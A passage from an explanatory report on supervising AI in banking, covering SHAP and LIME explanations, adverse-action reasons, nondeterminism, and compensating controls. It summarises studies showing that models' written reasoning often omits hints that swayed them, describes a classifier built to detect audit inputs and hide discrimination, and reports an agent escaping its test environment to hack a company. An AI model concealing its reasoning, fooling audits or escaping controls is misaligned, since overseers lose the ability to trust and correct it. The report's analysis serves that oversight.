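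The paper's American material predates SR 26-2, in which the agencies accepted interpretability measures and so moved some way towards the paper's recommendations.

### How Shapley attribution works

SHAP, one of the most widely used post hoc methods, explains the gap between an applicant's estimated risk and the average by assigning a share of it to each fact about the applicant. It adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among partners who contribute unequally.

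Suppose a card issuer, whose customers are riskier than our bank's, estimates default risk from income and card utilisation, the share of existing credit limits that the applicant has already used. The average estimate across all its applicants is 10%. For one applicant with a low income and nearly full cards, the model's estimate is 30%. The issuer refuses the application because it declines anyone above 5%. How much of the extra 20 points comes from income, and how much from utilisation?

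The method calculates what the model would estimate from only one of the facts. For income, it combines the applicant's income with the utilisation figure of each member of a reference group in turn, then averages the model's estimates. With all applicants as the reference group, the average is 14%. Combining the applicant's utilisation with each member's income instead gives an average of 20%.

The contribution of each fact depends on which one comes first, because a low income is more dangerous for someone whose cards are full. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order:

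| Order | Income adds | Utilisation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then utilisation | 14 − 10 = 4 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| Utilisation, then income | 30 − 20 = 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 7 | 13 |

The two averages add up to the full 20 points, and utilisation is the main reason for the refusal.

With *n* facts, the contribution of fact *i* is the sum, over every set *S* of the other facts, of |*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]. Here |*S*| is the number of facts in the set, *v*(*S*) is the average estimate when the model has only those facts, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those facts come before *i*. Thirty facts produce more than a billion sets, so the software avoids evaluating them all. It can often compute the exact answer quickly for decision trees, but for most other models it estimates the answer from a sample.

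Suppose the issuer instead compares the same applicant with people who only just passed, whose average estimate is 4%. Most of them have reasonable incomes, so a low income stands out more. Against this group, the estimate is 16% with income alone and 10% with utilisation alone. Income adds 12 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 16. Utilisation adds 6 or 14, an average of 10.

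The main reason for the refusal has changed from utilisation to income, although the model, the applicant and the 30% estimate are the same. Both calculations are correct, but one compares the applicant with everyone who applied and the other with people who barely got a card.

### Where post hoc explanations fail

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe two other common methods. LIME varies an applicant's details slightly, measures how the estimate changes, and fits a simple model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". This is often the most useful answer for a customer, but several changes might have reversed the decision, and the bank has to choose which to mention.

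All of these methods can be inaccurate. SHAP replaces some of an applicant's details with other people's, which can create applicants who could not exist, such as someone who earns $25,000 a year and pays $6,000 a month on a mortgage. The model's training data contains nobody like this, so its estimates for them mean little, but SHAP still includes them in its average.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer could manipulate the explanations these two methods produce. They built a classifier that judged real people by race alone but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial cases that the methods generate. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless rule, so a validator who received only the explanations from a supplier could miss the discrimination.

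Explanations can also be unstable. If a decision tree splits applicants at an income of $40,000, two otherwise identical applicants earning $39,950 and $40,050 may get different main reasons for their outcomes. Since there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, a plausible one may go unchallenged.

Validators can still test an explanation method by building a simple model with known drivers on the bank's own data and checking that the method finds those drivers. They can also use the method to explain 1,000 refusals against two or three reasonable reference groups. If the four main reasons change with the reference group for 130 applicants, the choice of group affects 13% of those refusal letters.

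### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that supervisors should openly recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. They propose that developers first justify a complex model against simpler ones in a variety of conditions. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls short of the firm's standards for explanation if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler alternatives, the shortfall is limited, the use is not too risky, and the firm adds safeguards such as frequent testing and human oversight. Their main argument is that banning such models would deny banks and their customers the benefits of better risk management.

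The paper is more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the money from shareholders that a bank must hold against losses. It suggests allowing complex models only for some kinds of lending, or applying a stricter output floor. Under the Basel III standards, a bank's own models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give $10 billion and the bank's model gives $6 billion, the bank must use $7.25 billion. With a floor of 85% for models that are hard to explain, it would have to use $8.5 billion and, at a 10% capital requirement, hold another $125 million. The bank could still benefit from a good model, but the higher floor would limit how far a hidden error could lower its capital requirement.

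One objection is that the trade-off is often small or absent. *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens, 2023) compared simple and opaque models on almost 100 datasets and found similar accuracy on about 70% of them. Requiring a complex model to be "unambiguously and significantly better" would then rule out many complex models, which is presumably the intent, but close cases would be hard to decide. Our bank's boosted trees, for instance, saved about $430,000 compared with a simple regression. That is worthwhile, but the head of lending and an examiner could reasonably disagree about whether the trees meet that standard.

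A deeper objection is that performance figures come from the past, and people want explanations partly to find out when the past is misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a classic medical case, a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One interpretable model learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because the hospital sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The most accurate model, a neural network, had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it there, and the researchers decided not to use the network. Better test results would not have revealed the problem, because the test data contained the same pattern.

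Supporters of the proposal can reply that firms would monitor the model after launch. Monitoring works reasonably well for fraud detection, where a bank learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, but less well for a five-year business loan.

The proposal would limit waivers to models with a small "explainability gap", but there is no agreed unit for measuring that gap. Supervisors can also waive only their own guidance, not a customer's legal rights. Overall, the case for waivers is fairly strong for internal tools that produce quick feedback and weak for decisions about individual customers.

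### The FSB's practice on explainability

The FSB, in its eighth practice, asks firms to choose more explainable AI where "appropriate and feasible" or consider compensating controls. It treats explainability as a means to accountability, sound models and compliance with the law. The June draft also accepts trade-offs. For example, better predictions may justify an opaque model in fraud detection, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting may warrant more explanation because of their effect on customers. This distinction is not clear-cut, because a wrongly frozen account can hurt a customer more than a refused credit card.

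The FSB wants firms to address limited explainability during design if they can. A firm may choose a simpler model when it performs about as well as a complex one. Otherwise it can apply post hoc methods, preferably more than one, since each has its own limitations. If explanation remains limited, the firm adds controls, and if those cannot bring the risk within its tolerance, it should consider a more explainable model or no AI at all, "even if performance is inferior". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues emphasize more what firms lose by giving up a better model.

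What counts as an explanation depends on the type of AI. The first two rows below follow the FSB's draft, and the third draws on Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

| Type of AI | Explaining its overall behaviour | Explaining one output |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning credit score | Main drivers across all borrowers | Main drivers for one borrower |
| AI agent | Its usual sequences of steps and common decision paths | The steps, tools and intermediate decisions behind one result |
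| Large language model | Very limited, since firms seldom know how the supplier trained it | No established method; the model's own account may not match how it reached the answer |

Much of the explanation for what an agent did is a log of its steps. Our bank's trading-desk agent might record that it read the client's email, identified a ten-year swap, called the model for ordinary swaps and sent the price. If the client had asked for a right to cancel, a reviewer could see at once which step went wrong. Logs of 1,000 quotes might show that the agent skipped its usual check of the client's credit limit in 40 of them, but they would not show why.

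DIGIT summarises the October version as calling for additional controls "where transparency is limited", whereas the June draft tied those controls to limited explainability. A bank relying on the summary might think fuller disclosure would solve the problem.

Supervisors also want to test explanations themselves. The FSB's draft describes Project Noor, in which the BIS Innovation Hub is working with authorities in Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia on tools that would let supervisors look inside firms' models. If it succeeds, an examiner could check a bank's explanation independently.

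### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before supervisors wrote about AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Small businesses with revenue of up to $1 million have rights broadly similar to those of consumers.

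Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the rule, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted. But the lender must give the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see its connection to creditworthiness.

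So the law requires a local explanation, which need not be a justification. Under the commentary, a lender using a credit score can choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average of all applicants or the average of people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

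These are the two reference groups in the card issuer's example. On a points-based scorecard, where each factor earns its own points, Shapley attribution exactly reproduces the commentary's calculation. The issuer can therefore defend either group, although they rank the two reasons differently. The ranking hardly matters with only two facts, because the letter can include both, but with thirty inputs the choice of group can decide which four reasons the applicant sees. The bank should pick one group in advance and record why, so that it cannot choose the group that gives the most convenient letter.

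The commentary is harder to apply to boosted trees. When factors interact, none of them has its own score to compare with an average, so it is unclear which results would count as "substantially similar." SHAP is a reasonable choice, but the rule does not guarantee that a lender using it complies.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed complex models directly in two circulars:

- In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It added that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation.
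- In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item from the sample form if it misstates the reason. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" will probably not do.

Neither circular is a safe basis for a compliance policy today. They explained existing law without creating new duties, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents as part of a general retreat from guidance. The duty to give reasons comes instead from the statute and the notice section of Regulation B, both still in force. In November 2025 the bureau proposed changes to Regulation B on unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but none to the notice section. Applicants can also sue for their actual losses and for punitive damages, which are capped at $10,000 for an individual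 and, for a class, at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

The principle in the 2023 circular still matters for our bank. In an earlier example, a language model read a business applicant's correspondence and rated its management from 1 to 5, and this rating was one of thirty inputs to the loan score. Suppose SHAP shows that a rating of 2 was the main reason for a refusal. The bank did score "quality of management", but citing that factor tells the applicant very little. To give a more specific reason, the bank has to know why the language model gave a 2. It could prompt the model for an explanation, and the model will readily generate a paragraph of reasons.

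### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text may look like human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it does reflect that process.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got there, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but wrong. This kind of tracing is not yet a practical tool for banks. It gave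 the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it requires access to the inside of the model, which banks seldom have when they rent one.

A more common test is to plant a hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions.

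Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though much less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, for example whether one river is longer than another and then whether it is shorter. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

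The evaluation group METR, however, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the hints in the usual tests of written reasoning are so easy to use that a model has no need to reason about them. When METR made the hints complicated enough to require reasoning, the models almost always wrote it out. This suggests that written reasoning is most reliable when the task is hard enough that the model needs it. It may therefore be reliable for a long calculation of a borrower's cash flow, but probably not for a first impression of the borrower's managers.

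In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 openly available reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in about 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. By one measure, the models mentioned the hint in about 87% of their working but in only about 29% of their final answers. A bank that keeps only the answers therefore loses much of the evidence. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of the working, or none of it.

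None of these studies covers the strongest models of December 2026 or tests credit decisions, so a bank should run its own test. For the management rating, staff could take 400 past files and add a sentence to each saying that a colleague thinks the managers are weak. If the rating falls in 120 files and the model's explanation mentions the colleague in 45 of them, the disclosure rate is about 38%, with a 95% interval of 29% to 46%. Staff should also run the original files twice, because some ratings will change by chance.

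With a result like that, the bank could not put the model's explanation in a refusal letter, but could still use it as a lead. If the model writes that the company changed its finance director three times in two years, a loan officer can check that in the file. But even if the claim is true, the rating may have depended on something else.

A safer design would have the language model extract facts, such as the number of finance directors in two years or the number of late filings, and staff could check a sample of them against the files. The loan score would then use those facts instead of the rating. SHAP could attribute a refusal to "three late filings", and the bank could give that reason in the letter. The score might be slightly less accurate without the overall rating, and the bank can measure the difference by comparing the two versions on past loans.

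## What consistency and predictability require

In the test of the management rating, staff had to run the original files twice because a language model may rate the same company's managers 3 one day and 4 the next. Bankers call this a consistency problem, but they also use "consistency" for several other problems, and a bank can solve one without solving the others.

In the narrow sense, consistency means that a system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Predictability means that people can say in advance what limits the system's behavior will stay within, including on new inputs. A system can have one without the other. The result of rolling a six-sided die varies from throw to throw, but it is always between one and six. Our bank's loan score gives an applicant the same estimate however often the bank runs it, yet nobody can be sure how it will treat an applicant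 unlike anyone in its training data.

### Five meanings of consistency

The memo drafter can fail in five different ways:

| Notion | What changes | What should stay the same | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical output | Nothing | Every character | Two memos on the same accounts differ in their third sentence |
| Equivalent meaning | Nothing | The facts and the recommendation | One run recommends the loan and the next does not |
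| Stability under rewording | The phrasing of the request | The substance | An officer who asks for "the main risks" reads about a lawsuit, and one who asks "what could go wrong" does not |
| Continuity across versions | The model | The substance, on the same files | After an update, memos no longer mention missed loan conditions |
| Like treatment | The customer | The result, if customers differ only in ways that should not matter | Of two bakeries with the same accounts, the memo praises the one whose owner writes better English |

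Engineers use "determinism" to mean identical output, which a computer can check. The other rows all require someone to decide what counts as the same substance, or which differences between customers should matter.

None of the five guarantees a correct answer. Accountants often put losses in brackets, so "(2.4)" in a column of millions means a loss of $2.4 million. A program that ignores brackets will read this as a profit on every run, and so will pass any test that only checks whether outputs are identical.

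A system can also be accurate on average but inconsistent from run to run. Suppose loan officers would rate a company's managers 3 out of 5, and the language model gives 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The model's average matches the officers' rating, so a validator who compares average ratings across many files will find nothing wrong. But if a rating of 2 raises the company's estimated chance of default from 5.5% to 7%, above the 6% cut-off, the bank declines the company on one run in three.

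### What the supervisory texts say

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers the subject most fully. Its June draft defines stability to include whether "the same task performed or query asked at different times" produces different outputs. The definition does not specify whether outputs must be identical or only equivalent in meaning. However, the firm mentioned earlier that repeats its queries to a language model does so to confirm that the output is "similar over time", so the FSB appears to have equivalent meaning in mind for generative AI. A footnote describes a "capability-reliability" gap, in which a system can do a task but not consistently enough for a firm to depend on it.

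Because the wording of a prompt matters so much, one insurer in the draft tells its claims staff how to write prompts to narrow the range of answers. The FSB notes that performance may degrade when a supplier changes a model's version, and that returning to the old one can be difficult or impossible.

Supervisory publications mention predictability mainly to warn firms not to take it for granted. The FSB lists the belief that AI "always operates predictably in the same environment" as a common misconception. It is particularly wary of agents that rely on a language model, because the model's randomness carries over into their actions. Such an agent might duplicate a task, do its tasks in the wrong order or act outside its permitted range.

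The other texts contain less, and the same word can mean different things in them:

| Text | Relevant wording | What it concerns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | "Frequent stability/repeatability testing" as a safeguard for models that are hard to explain | Repeat runs, and behaviour in varying conditions | How close two outputs must be |
| SR 26-2, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* | "An assessment of a model's reliability and its limitations" | Whether a model performs as expected | Repeat runs and rewording |
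| CFTC staff letter | "Reliability, security, and capacity" | Whether systems keep working | Whether their answers vary |
| GAO report of 2025 | Firms are cautious where "a high degree of reliability or explainability is important" | Dependability in general | Repeat runs |
| SEC examination priorities for 2026 | Advice "consistent" with the client's profile | Whether advice suits the client | Whether the same client would get the same advice again |

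GAO's 2021 accountability framework applies the word "reproducible" to the metrics an organisation chooses, not to the output of its AI.

The gap in SR 26-2 is understandable because the models it covers rarely vary from run to run. A loan-scoring model made of 400 decision trees, for example, gives the same answer each time it runs on the same application. The guidance uses the word "deterministic" only in the passage that excludes simple rule-based software. Most systems that do vary are generative, and the agencies excluded those too.

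The texts also deal poorly with updates by suppliers. Exchanges must give CFTC staff advance notice only of changes they have planned. If a supplier changes a rented language model without warning, the exchange has not planned the change and may not know about it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that some model guidance requires a process for model changes, although it is unclear what counts as a change in an AI model. Under SR 26-2, how often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes, which the bank can judge only if it knows about the changes.

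Discussion of whether similar applicants are treated alike focuses mainly on discrimination between groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate because of race, sex, age and certain other characteristics, but it doesn't forbid them to treat two similar applicants differently by chance. The duty to give reasons may cover some of these cases. If the bank declines a company because the language model happened to rate its managers 2, but would have approved it on another run, "quality of management" is at best an incomplete reason.

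The FSB treats consistency between customers mostly as a benefit of AI. In one of its case studies, a regional bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" for small-business lending, partly to make decisions more consistent. The bank reports that a preliminary credit proposal now takes 15 minutes instead of more than a day and that the tool extracts financial data with over 80% accuracy, but the case study has no figure for consistency.

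### The EU's accuracy and robustness article

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes consistency a legal requirement for high-risk systems. They must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the provider must state their accuracy in the instructions for use. High-risk uses include scoring the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies. Our bank's loan score would be covered if the bank used it on consumers in the EU, but the memo drafter would not.

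Article 15 requires the quality of the system to stay constant. A credit-scoring model that keeps its stated accuracy from year to year could meet this requirement even if two runs on the same applicant sometimes gave different scores, though a large difference would count against its robustness. Compared with SR 26-2, the article adds legal force and a duty to publish accuracy figures to users, but it is no more specific about how closely repeat runs must agree.

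These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone them, and those for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027.

### Why a language model varies at temperature zero

Before each new token (a word or part of one), a language model scores every candidate. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random, which is called sampling. Each probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature), where temperature is a setting, so a lower temperature makes the draw favour the leading candidates more strongly.

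Suppose a model drafting a memo has written "The managers are" and scores the possible next words "experienced" at 2.0, "capable" at 1.5 and "stretched" at 0.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 55%, 33% and 12%. At 0.5, "experienced" rises to about 71% and "stretched" falls below 4%. At zero, the software always chooses the highest-scoring word, so a bank that uses this setting might expect the same memo every time.

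It often gets a different one because the scores themselves change slightly. Computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

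Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of such additions for each token. If "experienced" scores 2.0001 and "capable" scores 2.0000, a tiny change in rounding can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the two memos can differ more with each sentence.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that a common explanation for why the order changes between runs is mostly wrong for language models. That explanation is that a chip's many cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. But when the company's researchers repeated a large multiplication on one chip 1,000 times, they got exactly the same result each time.

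They traced the variation to the other users of the server. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its additions, and therefore their order. The server would give exactly the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but the bank controls only its own request. If a hotel chain's chatbot is busy at the same moment, the bank's memo may come out differently, even though no data passes between the two customers.

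In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues found that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the type of chip could also significantly change a model's answers. The effect was greatest in reasoning models, because a small rounding difference early in their written reasoning can cause the rest to diverge. In one such model, accuracy varied by as much as 9% depending on the configuration.

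Finally, the supplier may change the model by putting a new version behind the same name, editing instructions that customers cannot see, or switching to a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. Temperature settings do not protect a bank from these changes. Unlike rounding, an update can shift the answers to thousands of files in the same direction.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

To see how much answers vary in practice, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model from Alibaba. The model generated 1,000 tokens each time and gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times.

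All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They diverged again later in the text.

The researchers then rewrote the code that adds up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. In the most difficult part, the usual software divides a list into as many equal pieces as suit the chip at that moment. The new software fixes the size of the pieces instead, so a list of 1,000 numbers always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

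The fix made the system slower. On one chip running a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after some tuning, about 60% longer than normal. The researchers had not put much effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the group soon added the method to SGLang, its open-source software for running language models, and sped it up so that answers took about a third longer than normal on average.

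The experiment used a single question, so the figure of 80 answers does not show how often a credit memo would change. The fix makes answers repeatable only on one type of chip with one version of the software. A different chip may give a different answer, though it would give that answer every time. A bank can install the fix itself if it runs an open model on its own machines, but if it rents a model, it depends on the supplier to install it.

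### Three measures of agreement

Under exact match, the strictest measure, two of the Feynman answers picked at random would agree less than 8% of the time. However, all 1,000 agreed on the place of birth, since Queens is part of New York City. The same results can therefore pass or fail depending on the measure.

| Measure | Suitable for | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Amounts, account numbers, codes | Counts "$4.2 million" and "$4,200,000" as a discrepancy |
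| Agreement on the decision | Recommendations, ratings, alerts | Passes two memos that recommend a loan for contradictory reasons |
| Agreement on extracted facts | Memos and summaries | Ignores anything that is not on the list of facts |

Suppose our bank runs the memo drafter twice on each of 100 credit files. The two memos for a file never match exactly, which is normal for several pages of prose. The two runs make the same recommendation on 96 files. The bank checks fifteen facts per file, or 1,500 in all, and 1,485 are the same in both runs.

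Some of the 96% agreement on the recommendation would happen by chance. If the drafter recommends 90% of loans, two statistically independent runs would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of files. The actual agreement is 14 percentage points above that level, out of a possible 18, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 78%. Agreement on facts is 99%, but if the 15 discrepancies fall in 15 different files, 15% of the files have at least one fact that changed between runs.

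The bank needs these figures before it can judge a new version of the model. Suppose it runs the old version twice on 1,000 past files and the recommendation changes in 25. It then runs the new version, and 60 recommendations differ from the old version's first run. Roughly 35 of the 60 are due to the update, and the rest would probably have happened anyway. Without the repeat run, the bank would attribute all 60 to the supplier's update. Even with the repeat run, it has to read the changed memos to see whether the new recommendations are better or worse.

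### How many runs are enough

If a file is run 16 times and gets the same recommendation each time, the evidence supports only the claim that the recommendation would be the same at least about 81% of the time. That figure is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, 16/(16 + 1.96²), which the bank used earlier for its sample of 500 documents. A 2025 study of output drift on financial tasks used 16 runs for each setting.

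A fairly unreliable system can easily give the same recommendation several times in a row. If one run in ten gave a different recommendation, the chance of 16 runs without a discrepancy would be 0.9^16, or about 19%.

With no discrepancies in 300 runs, the bank can be much more confident. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a rate above 1% is unlikely. The Wilson interval is slightly more cautious here and puts the limit at 1.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Even 1% may be too much for a bank that processes 40,000 documents a month, since it could mean 400 documents whose reading depends on when the bank ran them.

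The Feynman experiment shows that a small test can easily miss a rare answer. Only 0.8% of the answers were "New York City". Someone who ran the question 16 times would have had an 88% chance of seeing only "Queens, New York", and after 300 runs the chance would still have been 9%.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and typical of normal use. If the bank sends all 300 runs when the supplier's servers are quiet, the batches may all be about the same size, which would make the answers look more consistent than they are at busy times. The bank should spread the runs over busy and quiet hours and over several days.

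The bank also has to decide which files to run repeatedly. Running one file 300 times shows how steady the system is on that file, which may be an easy one, while running 300 files twice each shows how often the result for a typical file changes but gives little information about any single file. A sensible plan is to run many files twice, then pick out those whose results changed or fell close to the bank's cut-off and run each of them many more times.

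### Whether supervisors should want determinism

Since determinism is possible, at least on a bank's own machines, supervisors could require it for important uses. The main benefit would be letting examiners replay a decision. Suppose an AI system writes in a memo that a borrower faces no lawsuits when the file mentions one. If the system is deterministic, staff can reproduce the mistake, which might not recur if the output varied. They can then change one part of the file at a time to find the cause.

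Determinism also stops people from trying again until they get the answer they want. If a system's output varies, a loan officer who wants a deal approved could regenerate the memo until it recommends the loan. If each draft has a 30% chance of doing so, five drafts give the officer an 83% chance of at least one favourable memo. Fraudsters could similarly resubmit a blocked payment until it goes through. A bank that gives the same answer to the same application can at least tell a customer that the decision did not depend on chance.

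A bank can replay a memo exactly even at a temperature above zero if it stores the seed and its software handles batches in the way Thinking Machines Lab proposed. The seed is the starting number for the formula that generates the random draws in sampling.

One objection to relying on determinism is that it guarantees the same output only for identical inputs, and no two customers send identical files. The two bakeries with the same accounts could each get a repeatable memo and still be treated differently because their owners write differently. Getting the same result in 300 runs of one file doesn't show that the system treats like cases alike, though an examiner might conclude that it does.

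Deterministic output can also hide uncertainty. Suppose two models each read 98% of 40,000 documents correctly. One is deterministic and always misreads the same 800 documents, while the other makes its errors at random, on mostly different documents each time. If the bank runs the random model twice, the results will disagree on about 1,570 documents, which staff can check, and both runs will be wrong on only about 16. Two runs of the deterministic model will match, so comparing them will catch none of its 800 errors. Real models fall between these extremes because they tend to misread difficult documents repeatedly, but some variation between runs is a useful warning of possible errors.

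Tuning a deterministic system carries a further risk. Staff may adjust the prompt until the system gets all 200 test files right, without noticing that on a dozen of them the right answer was only slightly more likely than the wrong one. A new chip or a new version could then reverse those dozen answers at once. Tests with several wordings and some randomness would have shown which files were close.

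A strict requirement would also narrow the choice of models, since banks rent many of the best ones and cannot control how the supplier runs them. That restriction seems hard to justify for memos that a human reads and corrects. The bank's own officers are also inconsistent, and two of them disagreed on 14 of 100 memos in the earlier grading exercise. Uniformity across the industry carries a risk as well. GAO describes herding, in which firms with similar models make the same decision at the same time and amplify a market swing, although some market participants expect models to be varied enough to prevent this.

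On balance, the case for determinism is strong where a system's output directly decides something for a customer or moves money, and weak where the output is a draft. Many processes contain both kinds of output, including the safer design for the management rating, in which the language model only extracts facts for the loan score to use. If the bank stores the extracted facts with each application, it can replay the decision exactly from those facts, even if the language model would now extract different ones. It can also measure how often the extracted facts change between runs and have a person check the changes that alter the decision.

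## Controls for systems that cannot be fully tested or explained

When a bank cannot fully test, explain or predict a system, it can add compensating controls, which are safeguards that limit what the system can do and how long an error can last. For example, a bank can store the facts that a language model extracted and have a person check the ones that change a lending decision, although the model itself remains just as inconsistent.

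Suppose a bank's software pays invoices based on a language model's readings, with limits of 50 payments an hour and $20,000 per payment. If the model starts misreading account numbers and staff notice after eight hours, as much as $8 million could have gone to the wrong people. Hourly checks would cut that maximum to $1 million. A daily cap of $500,000 would limit the day's loss to that amount even if nobody checked. The bank can set all of these limits without knowing why the model misreads account numbers.

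In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists controls for systems that are hard to explain. They include stricter limits on use, challenger models, stress tests, tighter control of data, more validation and closer human scrutiny after launch. Some of these help the bank learn more about the system, while others limit the damage when it fails. Testing of the memo drafter is soon limited because there is no single correct memo, so the bank has to rely heavily on controls that limit the damage.

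### The assumption of independence

The case for compensating controls rests on two premises. The first is that harm depends on what a system can reach as well as on how good it is, which is sound. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper that sets no policy, applies this premise to agents, whose implications depend on their access and the controls around them as well as on the model's capability. The assumption that the control works independently of the system's faults is weak.

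A payment cap is almost independent of the model. It compares the payment with a limit, so it blocks a $5 million payment above that limit whether the cause was a misread invoice or fraud. A loan officer who reviews a memo drafted by the model is less independent, because the officer starts from the model's account of the borrower. If a fluent memo omits a lawsuit, nothing in it prompts the officer to look for one.

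A second language model may not be an independent check on the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one public set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

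A system can also defeat a control by acting on it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped the controlled testing environment meant to contain it and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A bank's agents will usually be less capable than a laboratory's newest model, but the bank should still set limits that the agents have no permission to change.

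### Approval, supervision and review

The Financial Stability Board's tenth practice is for firms to match human oversight to a system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. In its June draft, the Board calls oversight meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also lists as a common misconception the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight.

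The forms of oversight in the draft differ mainly in when a person steps in. Someone may have to approve each output before it takes effect ("human-in-the-loop"), or may watch the system run and intervene when necessary ("human-on-the-loop"). Staff can also check outputs afterwards, and customers can appeal. For our bank's memo drafter, these catch different things:

| Oversight | At our bank | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
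|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The loan officer corrects each draft before the credit committee sees it | A revenue figure that differs from the accounts | A lawsuit that the draft omits; a gradual change across many memos |
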